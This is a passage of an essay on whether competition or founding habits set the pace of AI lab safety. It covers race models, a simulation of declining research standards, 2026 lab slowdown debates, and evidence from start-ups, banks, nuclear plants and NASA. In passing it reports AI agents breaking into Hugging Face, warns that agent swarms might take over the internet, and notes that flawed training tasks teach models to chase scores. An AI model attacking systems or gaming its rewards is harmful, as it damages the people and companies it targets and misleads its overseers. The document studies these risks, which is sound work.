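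After the race, only the winner's safety matters. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, no team minds who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

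Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, it would score 0.8. The other team could beat that with a safety just under 0.2, which would give it almost a 20% chance of success, and it prefers that to losing. So the leader cuts its safety to 0.4 and scores 1.0. To match that score, the second team would have to drop all its precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it has no reason to try. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

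If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety of 0.8. The second team could then win only with a safety just under 0.4, and winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth 0.4 (an 80% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5). The second team would therefore stay out, and the risk of disaster would be 20%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

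These are the average risks when µ is 2 and enmity is 1, from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive:

| What each team knows | The winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk with two teams | With three | With five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | lead/e | 42% | 53% | 67% |

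Here n is the number of teams. The top row shows most clearly why extra teams are dangerous. If a team gives up one percentage point of safety, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but a disaster becomes one point more likely if that team wins. With two teams, each wins half the time, so the added risk is also half a point and neither gains by cutting safety. With three, each wins only a third of the time, so the added risk falls to a third of a point and a team gains by cutting. The teams keep cutting until safety has fallen to two thirds, where success is worth so much less that they no longer gain from a further cut.

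Information about how strong each team is makes a race more dangerous because teams can use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by dropping precautions, and a leader that knows its rival is close can't take many without risking its lead. When no team knows its own strength or its rivals', each prepares for the average case.

Neither result holds in every case. Open information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. Extra teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own strength and capability matters much more than shortcuts. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take shortcuts and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

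Labs react to news about each other. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, OpenAI set an internal model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics after staff saw rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. Labs also withhold information from each other. The introduction to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. Armstrong and colleagues see some value in such secrecy, but warn that it makes it harder for labs to build the trust they need to agree on a slower pace.

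The model has only one race and one prize, whereas real labs release a series of systems and can lose customers after an accident. It also assigns capability by luck, so a careful team can't build tools that make it faster later. Habits play almost no part, except perhaps through enmity, which depends on how people feel about their rivals. Founders who would be glad to see another lab succeed could be more careful than founders who would hate it.

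### When careless methods spread by themselves

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams deliberately trade safety for a better chance of winning. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, show that standards can fall even if every researcher is honest and none responds to incentives. In their simulation, 100 university research groups, which they call labs, compete to publish.

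Each lab has a fixed level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which represents how careful its methods are. Careful work takes time, so in each time step a lab starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). A lab with an effort of 75 starts about 62 studies in 100 steps, and a lab with an effort of 1 starts 100. One in ten new hypotheses is true. Every lab has the same chance of detecting a true effect, called its power, W, which starts at 0.8. The chance that a lab wrongly confirms a false hypothesis is W/(1 + (1 − W)e), which is initially 5% at an effort of 75 and 67% at an effort of 1. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

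Over 100 time steps, the formulas give these averages:

| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 10 | 80 | 6.4 | 19.2 | 75% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one. It also publishes more true findings, though readers would struggle to tell them from the false ones.

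After each step, the simulation picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one that has earned the most from its publications, much as a successful professor's students found their own labs. The new lab inherits its parent's effort, with an occasional small random change. No lab decides to lower its effort, but the average falls towards the minimum over a million steps.

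Smaldino and McElreath tried to stop this with replication, in which labs repeat each other's published studies. They made the penalty for a failed replication 100 times the reward for a new finding, but effort still collapsed. Even when half of all studies were replications, the decline only slowed, because some careless labs always escaped detection, and those labs had published the most. A later paper, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, offers more hope that changing how funders and journals reward researchers could help.

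There is some real evidence of the same pattern. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. This did not improve over the period, even though a widely cited paper drew attention to the problem in 1962. They concede the evidence isn't conclusive, since researchers might also be choosing weak methods on purpose.

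This model is partly consistent with the argument about early habits, because it assumes that a lab keeps its founding level of effort for life, which is an extreme form of imprinting. In the model, competition decides only which habits spread, and that takes many generations of labs. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and few have closed. So if competition has made those labs hastier, they have probably adjusted to each other, as in the race model, or promoted their fastest people.

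### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

People at the labs had begun to describe their position in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. It quotes Sam Altman, shaken by the Hugging Face break-in, as suggesting that developers might have to pace AI so that society could prepare. According to Semafor, 1,224 AI workers signed a petition that summer asking for regulation to slow frontier AI development.

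On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that he had considered Anthropic the more cautious company. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." This is one man's judgement after less than a year at Anthropic, but it is what we would expect if competition decides the pace.

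Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

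His plan had three steps, of which Anthropic could take only the first on its own. First, it would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, governments would negotiate with authoritarian states.

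Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised similar access for evaluators. Elon Musk agreed too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected research to continue at the same speed while companies held back what they had developed.

Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA sells most of the chips that labs train on, opposed the idea. At a conference on 15 September he told companies to run as fast as they could but to hold back each product until they were sure it was safe, according to Antena 3's *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*. He saw no need for new rules. In an interview quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", but he called Amodei's concerns a distraction.

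President Trump called the warnings a hoax and said a slowdown would help China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. He told the big labs to slow down on their own if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

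Sacks and Huang were in effect denying that competition decides the pace. If a lab can stop whenever it likes, it is choosing to hurry. Sacks pointed out that labs would face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, so commercial pressure can also favour caution. But a lab pays those claims only after an attack, and perhaps only if somebody traces the attack to the lab, while it can lose customers to a faster rival within weeks.

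On 29 September the White House and six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an agreement on advanced AI. Trump called it "morally binding", and it relies on the companies to regulate themselves, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The agreement did little to change the companies' incentives, since breaking it carries no legal penalty.

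### What the labs then did

Both leading labs slowed down somewhat without a binding agreement. Besides cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September. Anthropic later postponed its next training run and adopted a 14-day wait before using new models to research future ones.

Anthropic kept releasing products, though. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The post complains that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay in training, because only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when the safety work is finished. The company's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that this makes the delay credible, since a false statement to investors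 carries legal risk, but argues that Anthropic presented old news as a new sacrifice.

Anthropic did nearly the reverse of what Musk had expected: it put off a training run while continuing to release models. The delay does little harm in the short term, because customers don't notice when a training run starts late. The harm comes months later, if a rival's next model is better.

In the race model, a team with a longer lead can take more safety precautions without falling behind. Anthropic's conduct fits this fairly well. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Since a lab without a lead would have had none to give up, Anthropic's caution in 2026 may reflect its position as much as its founding habits.

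OpenAI's pause is harder to explain this way because, by Karpf's account, the company was losing to Anthropic at the time. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, so carrying on as before had become legally and politically riskier.

### A shared limit on capability

A lab that slows down alone helps its rivals, but if all the labs stop at the same point, none loses its place. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measurement for setting that point. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of four means the model is about as unsure as if it were guessing among four equally likely options, so lower is better.

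OpenAI tracks the logarithm of this number on text its models have not seen in training. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Pachocki wanted developers to promise not to go below a common limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He didn't say what the first limit should be.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could move as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The two argued that shared standards would stop the more cautious labs from losing out. They said they were making costly decisions, such as the September pause, without knowing whether other labs held themselves to comparable standards.

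As a first step, OpenAI published its perplexity figures, which competitors can use to judge its progress. In the race model, this kind of openness can make everyone less safe. But a shared limit can't work unless labs can check that the others are keeping to it, so publishing the figures is worthwhile if an agreement follows and may be harmful if none does.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he found three drawbacks in this one. The most serious is that it covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning afterwards can make a model much more capable without changing its score, as these figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* show:

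| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (log-perplexity) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki might answer that later training only draws out abilities that pre-training has already created. Even so, the table shows how much a lab can draw out while staying within the limit.

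Kaplan also objects that labs could manipulate the measure, and that limiting pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed practice tasks can teach models to chase scores. The research groups in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation go wrong in a similar way, because publications are easier to measure than care. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models, attempts to get past monitoring, external auditors working in the labs, and a wait before a lab uses a new model to build its successor.

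By 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their figures but had not agreed on a limit. Each preferred measures close to its own practice. OpenAI has long tracked perplexity, while Anthropic already had outside evaluators and a 14-day wait. The disagreement could be honest, since people trust the tools they know, but these preferences also let each lab ask its rivals to adopt practices it already follows.

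### The reply from those who stress habit

Those who stress habit can point out that labs under similar pressure have behaved differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all faced the same Chinese competition and the same American government. But when OpenAI and Anthropic backed the petition for a slower pace in the summer of 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed it, arguing that superintelligence shouldn't belong to a few institutions.

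This is only a difference in what the companies said. Meta also had different interests, because a slowdown might have preserved the other two labs' lead. The frontier labs' records, compared in a later section, are better evidence of how differently they have acted.

Amodei's more ambitious reply is a "race to the top", in which a careful lab changes the competitive pressure on other labs. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Labs competing for staff then have a reason to be careful, even though competition for customers can reward haste.

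Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may flatter a new employer, so rivals could get a false idea of what matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead on safety, which makes others race too. He thinks it could still set an example from second place. Amodei accepts part of this, saying that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field.

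Separating the two views requires seeing what happens when labs change places. Suppose the leading lab tests each model for 30 days before release and its rival tests for 10, and then the rival takes the lead. If competition decides the pace, the labs should swap testing periods, whereas if habit decides it, each should keep its own. If both end up at 20 days, position and habit each explain half of the original gap.

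The comparison has to cover the same months for both labs, since an accident like the one at Hugging Face can make everybody more careful at once. It also needs records that the labs don't write themselves. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be good to watch, because it will hurt the company most when a rival is just behind or has already overtaken it. Evaluators with the access Amodei has promised could check whether staff still keep to the wait then.

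## Do founding habits last? Evidence from start-ups and banks

Frontier labs are too few and too young to show how long founding habits last, so the best evidence comes from other companies. In the 1990s, researchers at Stanford asked the founders of young technology firms how they had originally intended to run their companies, and followed the firms until 2001. Three economists later studied whether banks that did badly in one financial crisis had learned enough to do better in the next.

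### How the Stanford researchers classified start-ups

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies covered Silicon Valley firms in fields such as computing, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) report in *Labor Pains* that they approached 376 firms in 1994 and 1995, and 173 agreed to take part. Each had at least ten employees, and the typical firm was six years old. The sample excludes firms that collapsed before hiring ten people, so the project can't show which habits help a start-up through its first months.

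Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". They asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. Burton (2001), in *The Company They Keep*, explains that the answers differed on three dimensions:

- Attachment is what keeps people at the firm: a family-like bond (which the researchers called love), interesting work, or money.
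- Selection is what the firm hires for: skills it needs now, long-term potential, or fit with the culture.
- Control is how the firm coordinates work: through colleagues and culture, professional standards, formal procedures, or direct supervision by the boss.

These options allow 36 combinations, but more than half of the firms fell into just five. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational Identities*, give the numbers for 156 firms:

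| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Control | Firms whose founder had it | Of those, firms whose later chief executive had it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Colleagues and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
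| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 5 | 3 |
| None of these | Various | Various | Various | 70 | 48 |

Two researchers classified every interview separately and usually agreed. When an answer was unclear, they recorded the options that make up the engineering blueprint (work, skills and control by colleagues), so that type may look more common than it was. They also worked out the types from the interviews instead of choosing them in advance. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) had found only four types among the first 100 firms.

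The blueprints describe how a firm hires, keeps and supervises people, which is not the same as its safety culture. They don't cover how much checking a product needs before release, so a commitment firm could be careful or reckless. At most, a firm that hires for fit may find it easier to preserve whatever attitude to checking it started with.

Founders were also describing plans they had made years before, and might have adjusted their memories to match what the firm became. If they had, the current chief executive's answers should have matched the firm at least as well as theirs did. But Hannan and colleagues report that founders' answers predicted how much management and administration a firm had at the time of the interviews, while current chief executives' answers did not. This is some of the project's best evidence that founders have a lasting influence. It doesn't prove that the influence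 was permanent, because a new chief executive might not have had time to change the structure.

### What happened to firms that changed

Hannan and colleagues traced the firms through company records and press reports until June 2001. They counted 29 failures: seven firms that disbanded, 11 that vanished without a trace, and 11 that were clearly failing when other companies bought them. The people who judged which purchases counted as failures did not know the firms' blueprints.

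The main result is that the hazard of failure, the rate at which surviving firms fail in each period, was about three times as high in firms that had changed their blueprint as in firms that had kept theirs. For example, if 4% of the surviving unchanged firms failed each year, about 12% of the changed ones would. After five years, 18% of the unchanged firms and 47% of the changed ones would have failed.

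The comparison adjusts for industry, revenue, venture capital, interest rates and the state of the stock market. Hannan and colleagues modelled the hazard as exp(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …), where each x is a characteristic of the firm or the economy and each a is its estimated weight. Each characteristic therefore multiplies the hazard by e^(ax). A change of blueprint counts as x = 1 and no change as x = 0, so a weight of 1.1 would roughly triple the hazard (e^1.1 ≈ 3).

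Hiring an outside chief executive had no clear effect on a firm's risk of failure if the blueprint stayed the same. This was surprising, since people often see a change of leader as more disruptive than a change of blueprint. However, only 18 firms had hired an outsider and kept their blueprint, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

None of the 11 firms founded on the commitment blueprint failed, including the four that had since changed it, but this could be luck. Of the 171 firms whose survival the researchers tracked, 17% failed. If each of the 11 had faced that average risk, there would have been about a 13% chance that all of them survived. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* reports that these firms were also the most likely to go public, which is some further evidence in favour of the blueprint.

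Among the 42 firms that went public after joining the study, market value grew about 5% a month more slowly at those whose blueprint had changed. In a summary for Stanford's business school, Rigoglioso (2007) reports long-term valuations nearly six times lower, which is roughly what 5% a month comes to over three years. Hannan and colleagues allowed for movements in the technology-heavy NASDAQ index, but 42 firms during the dotcom boom and crash are a poor guide to how much a change would slow growth in ordinary times.

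### Why change might do harm

One explanation is that change drives out the people who know how the firm works. Baron and colleagues had usable figures on staff turnover for 101 firms, which lost an average of 13% of their employees a year. Firms that had changed their blueprint lost more, even after the researchers allowed for size, age, industry and changes of chief executive.

The effect was larger than they reported. They estimated the square root of turnover, which was 2.594 for a firm with no change and rose by 0.66 for each dimension that changed. They concluded that changing all three added 3.9 percentage points to annual turnover, but they got this figure by squaring only the increase, (3 × 0.66)². They should have squared the full root with and without the changes, then compared the results. Their equation predicts turnover of about 7% without a change and 21% with all three.

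Long-serving employees seem to have left in the greatest numbers. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share who had joined in the past six months was 5.1 points higher, even among firms with similar recent turnover. Firms with higher turnover also tended to have slower revenue growth.

This supports the third premise of the argument about early habits, that they become harder to reverse over time. A firm can't easily return to its old way of working once the people who remember it have gone. Likewise, a lab that wanted to become more careful might lose the engineers who best understood its fast release process just when it needed them to add checks.

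The effect on turnover also depended on what the firm changed to. Dropping the commitment or star blueprint tended to raise turnover sharply, while the one firm that moved from bureaucracy to engineering had unusually low turnover. Firms that had been bureaucracies from the start also kept their staff well. One founder's first task as chief executive was to write an employee handbook, and she set up systems fit for a far larger company. Baron and colleagues suspect that founders like her hired people who were ready for a bigger organisation. Even so, Rigoglioso reports that bureaucracies and autocracies had the highest failure rates and grew most slowly in value.

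### Whether change caused the failures

Firms may have changed their blueprints because they were already in trouble. Michael Hannan, who led the 2006 study, told Rigoglioso that firms often changed how they managed people to cut costs, and interviews suggested that some had tightened control under pressure from investors during a cash shortage. A firm that is running out of money is more likely both to change its blueprint and to fail, even if the change does no harm or delays the failure.

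The study's design rules out part of this problem. The researchers recorded each change before the failures they counted, so the failures can't have caused the changes. But they didn't know when in a firm's history the change happened or how healthy the firm was at the time. They controlled for revenue, which partly reflects a firm's health, but many of the figures were missing, and revenue doesn't show whether customers are about to leave or the founders have fallen out. Hannan and colleagues accept that factors they didn't measure could explain the link.

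The tripled hazard is therefore not a good argument for leaving a lab's culture alone. It would be if similar firms had changed their blueprints at random. But firms may have changed them when they were already in danger, and the data fit that explanation about as well as the explanation that change itself is dangerous.

### How often blueprints lasted

Hannan and colleagues' table of founders' and later chief executives' blueprints shows a change in 62 of the 156 firms, or 40%, but they give the share as 49% in their text. The table groups all the firms that fitted none of the five types, so it may miss some that moved from one unusual blueprint to another. Baron and colleagues used a stricter measure and fewer firms, and found that 56% had changed on at least one of the three dimensions.

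Around half of these firms had already changed their founding blueprint by the time the typical one was six years old. Bureaucracies more than tripled, from eight to 26, and 12 of the new ones had begun as engineering firms. Hannan told Rigoglioso that formal control works better as a company grows. Growth therefore seems to have pushed firms towards bureaucracy whatever their founders had wanted. People who stress competition would expect AI labs under the same pressure to change in a similar way.

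The blueprint was unchanged on all three dimensions in 64% of firms still led by a founder, but in only 24% of the others. Part of this gap may come from the method, since a founder who was still chief executive could have answered both sets of questions and would tend to give consistent answers. Boards that want a different kind of company may also replace the founder to get it. Even so, the gap suggests that many of an organisation's apparent habits are those of the person running it.

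### When founders leave

A later study, *The Sustainability Orientation of New Ventures* (Daub, Rasche and Lemmens, 2023), examined 375 American firms founded in 2013. Firms that cared about sustainability at the start tended to care about it later, even if their aims were mainly financial. But the effect weakened when founders left and when outside investors joined the board. Concern for sustainability resembles safety culture more than a hiring blueprint does, because it too can conflict with making money. If safety culture follows the same pattern, it could weaken at an AI lab when founders leave or outside investors join the board.

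An imprint can change gradually without disappearing. *Imprinting beyond the founding phase* is based on close observation of a social venture whose founders left soon after they started it. Their imprint continued to develop after they left, and both the new leaders and the staff helped shape it.

*Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* (Becker, 2025) uses company archives to follow the German optics manufacturer Zeiss from 1846 to 1990, and finds that its founders had a lasting influence. This shows that founders' influence can last for more than a century, but not that it usually does. A historian can only follow a company for that long if it survives, and a company with such good archives may be unusually attached to its past.

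How long a habit lasts also depends on what counts as the habit. *Adaptation or Persistence?* followed eight young ventures and found that specific arrangements changed often, usually in small steps, while the founders' general ideas about how to organise work changed less. The Stanford project measured those general ideas, so it offers little evidence about how long a particular practice survives. An AI lab might change the number of days it allows for outside testing every year but still believe that outsiders should test every model. It could be worse for safety if a lab kept the test but stopped caring about the result.

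A lasting habit isn't necessarily an advantage. Motley and co-authors analysed 1,060 ventures and found that those started in a fast-changing environment by founders from varied professional backgrounds were more likely to survive if the environment became even more changeable, but less likely to achieve a successful sale or flotation if it became calmer. A lab might likewise benefit from habits of working fast while its products are simple, then suffer from them once it builds agents. David Robinson has made a similar complaint about OpenAI.

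### Banks in two crises

In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) studied 347 American banks to test whether a frightening experience breaks a habit. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt. The crisis that followed brought down a large hedge fund and cost banks about a quarter of their stock-market value on average, and a worse crisis began nine years later.

Under the learning hypothesis, a bank that suffers badly in a crisis becomes more cautious, so the worst performers of 1998 should have done relatively well in the second crisis. Under the business model hypothesis, a bank's way of making money exposes it to crises and doesn't change, so the same banks should have done badly again. If every crisis is unique, a bank's results in the two crises should be unrelated.

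The same banks tended to do badly again. For each percentage point of value a bank lost in 1998, it lost a further 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks that did worse in 1998 were also more likely to fail. By the end of 2009, 7.5% of the sample had failed. A bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation (12.5 percentage points) lower had a risk of failure about five percentage points higher.

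Only 43% of the banks had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006, but the link between losses in the two crises was not detectably weaker at those with a new one. Banks' 1998 losses did not predict their returns in the calm period from July 2005 to December 2006, and share returns from 1997, an ordinary year, did not predict losses in the later crisis. The banks that did badly in both crises were therefore not simply bad banks.

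The head of Lehman Brothers, who had also run it in 1998, said early in 2008, "We learned a ton in '98", but the bank collapsed that September. At Goldman Sachs, by contrast, an executive who remembered 1998 got permission in 2004 to borrow for longer periods, so that lenders could not withdraw their money so suddenly.

The persistence was far from complete. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that 44% of the banks in the worst-performing third in the 1998 crisis were in the worst third again in the later one. That was 51 banks, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The link came mainly from the worst-hit fifth of banks in 1998, and it appeared only among the larger half of the sample. This may be because large organisations are harder to change, or because large banks expected the government to rescue them.

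Before both crises, the 51 banks had borrowed more, relied more on short-term loans, and grown faster than other banks. In the three years before the second crisis, their assets grew 70% faster than other banks' assets. Differences in growth accounted for about a quarter of the link between the two crises, and short-term borrowing for almost none of it. Culture might explain the rest, but the economists had no measure of it to test this.

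Most of these banks already existed before 1998, so these results are evidence about persistence rather than founding. They also give no sign that the weakness compounded. A bank that lost ten points more than another in 1998 lost about 6.6 points more a year in the second crisis, or roughly ten over the eighteen months. The gap was about the same in both crises, although their different severity makes them hard to compare. The Stanford data can't show whether early habits compound in start-ups either, because the researchers recorded each firm's blueprint only at founding and once afterwards.

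Fahlenbrach and colleagues also acknowledge that some banks may have learned from the first crisis and been unlucky in the second. A bank could have moved its money into investments that everyone considered safe but that failed in 2007. But the banks that did badly in both crises had entered the second with more debt and riskier funding than the rest, so they don't seem to have been cautious.

A bank might also have understood the danger and accepted it. Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that shareholders could have expected to gain more in the good years than they would lose in a crisis. In that case the banks were responding to incentives that had not changed since 1998, and a scare would not have altered their behaviour. An AI lab could likewise carry on as before after a serious incident if the harm fell mostly on other people and its customers stayed.

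## Can safety culture be changed? Evidence from spaceflight, nuclear power, aircraft and software

Many banks went through a frightening year in 1998 and then carried on as before. NASA, the American nuclear industry, Boeing and Microsoft each promised to give more weight to safety or security after a disaster or a run of attacks, and enough time has passed to see what came of those promises. But judging whether a safety culture has changed means measuring it, and the usual method has serious weaknesses.

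### What safety surveys measure

Researchers usually ask employees what they think their organisation really cares about. The answers describe its safety climate, which is how employees see its safety policies, procedures and practices. Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, give examples of survey questions in which employees say how far they agree that "Safety is given a high priority by management" or, in a survey for the trucking industry, that "Company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety".

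Jiang and colleagues combined results from 120 groups of workers, more than 81,000 people. The correlation between safety climate and safe behaviour, such as following procedures, was 0.49 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with accidents and injuries was only −0.14, meaning that workers who rated the climate higher had fewer accidents. The link with behaviour probably looks stronger than it is, because workers often describe both the climate and their own conduct, and cheerful people may rate both highly. The link with accidents may look weaker than it is, since as many as two thirds of workplace injuries in the United States may go unreported.

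It is also unclear whether a poor safety climate comes before injuries or follows them. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that counted injuries after the climate survey from those that counted injuries before it. For whole teams and workplaces, the correlation between climate and later injuries was −0.24. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of the workplaces in the worse half for climate would also be in the worse half for injuries, compared with 50% if there were no link.

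But past injuries predicted climate slightly better, with a correlation of −0.29. People who have seen a colleague get hurt seem to lower their opinion of management. Jiang and colleagues found a bigger gap for individual workers. The correlation was about 0.13 closer to zero when the accidents came after the survey rather than before it, which would remove most of the link. So a score that rises after a reform may only mean that the company happened to have fewer accidents that year.

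Beus and colleagues found that the part of the surveys that most reliably predicted later injuries was whether employees believed managers were committed to safety.

### The survey of American nuclear plants

Most of this research concerns injuries to individual workers, such as falls, which may have little to do with whether a reactor melts down or an AI agent escapes. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, came closer to the kind of failure that worries people about AI. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed 2,876 people at 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. They averaged the answers to 60 questions at each site and compared them with records of how the site performed in that year and the next:

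| Measure of poor performance | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings traced to human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
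| Accidents that kept staff from their normal work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

With only 63 sites, a correlation weaker than about 0.25 could easily be due to chance. Sites with better scores had fewer unplanned shutdowns in both years, but the scores had no clear link with the rate of staff accidents in either year. A plant can evidently be good at preventing staff accidents and bad at running its reactor, or the reverse.

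Morrow and colleagues warn that they can't say whether culture caused the better performance, because they surveyed the plants only once. Some of their measures also depend on inspectors' judgement, and an inspector who has heard that a plant is badly run may look harder for faults. Two of the three researchers worked for the regulator and the third for the industry's inspection institute, so they knew the data well but weren't outsiders.

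Questions about people's own sense of responsibility were the least useful. Staff rated themselves 6.54 out of 7 on average, with little difference between plants, and their answers predicted almost nothing. Questions about whether colleagues looked for and reported problems were much better predictors.

### NASA after Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. A presidential commission found that NASA had made a contractor prove that launching was unsafe, rather than prove that it was safe.

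NASA's response was expensive and appeared thorough. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the agency took 32 months to redesign the booster and return to flight. It appointed new directors at three of its centres, moved control of the shuttle to its headquarters and opened a central safety office. The commission had wanted this office to have direct authority over all NASA safety work, but each spaceflight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to its director.

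After the Cold War, NASA had less money and could no longer justify its plans as part of a contest with the Soviet Union, but it kept most of them. Daniel Goldin, who ran the agency from 1992 to 2001, promised to work "faster, better, cheaper". He drew on a school of management that regards separate checks as unnecessary and sometimes harmful, because the people doing the work should answer for its quality. When staff told him that cuts would make the shuttle less safe, he called the warning "a bunch of crap".

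Over about a decade, the shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power. Its workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and the number of NASA employees within it fell from 3,781 to 1,718. NASA gave contractors more of the work, including some of the safety oversight. Meanwhile, the shuttle had to keep to a timetable for building the International Space Station.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, and another seven people died. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had come off on most earlier flights, and staff had come to accept it, as they had once accepted worn seals (the normalisation of deviance again). The investigation board concluded that the organisation's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It thought the habits of 1986 had returned, including too little concern when equipment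 behaved unexpectedly, safety staff who did not speak up, and pressure to meet the schedule.

This parallel calls for a little caution. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Diane Vaughan wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the two accidents. Her theory of how people drift into danger came from Challenger, so she was bound to look for the same pattern. But the budget and staffing figures don't depend on her theory.

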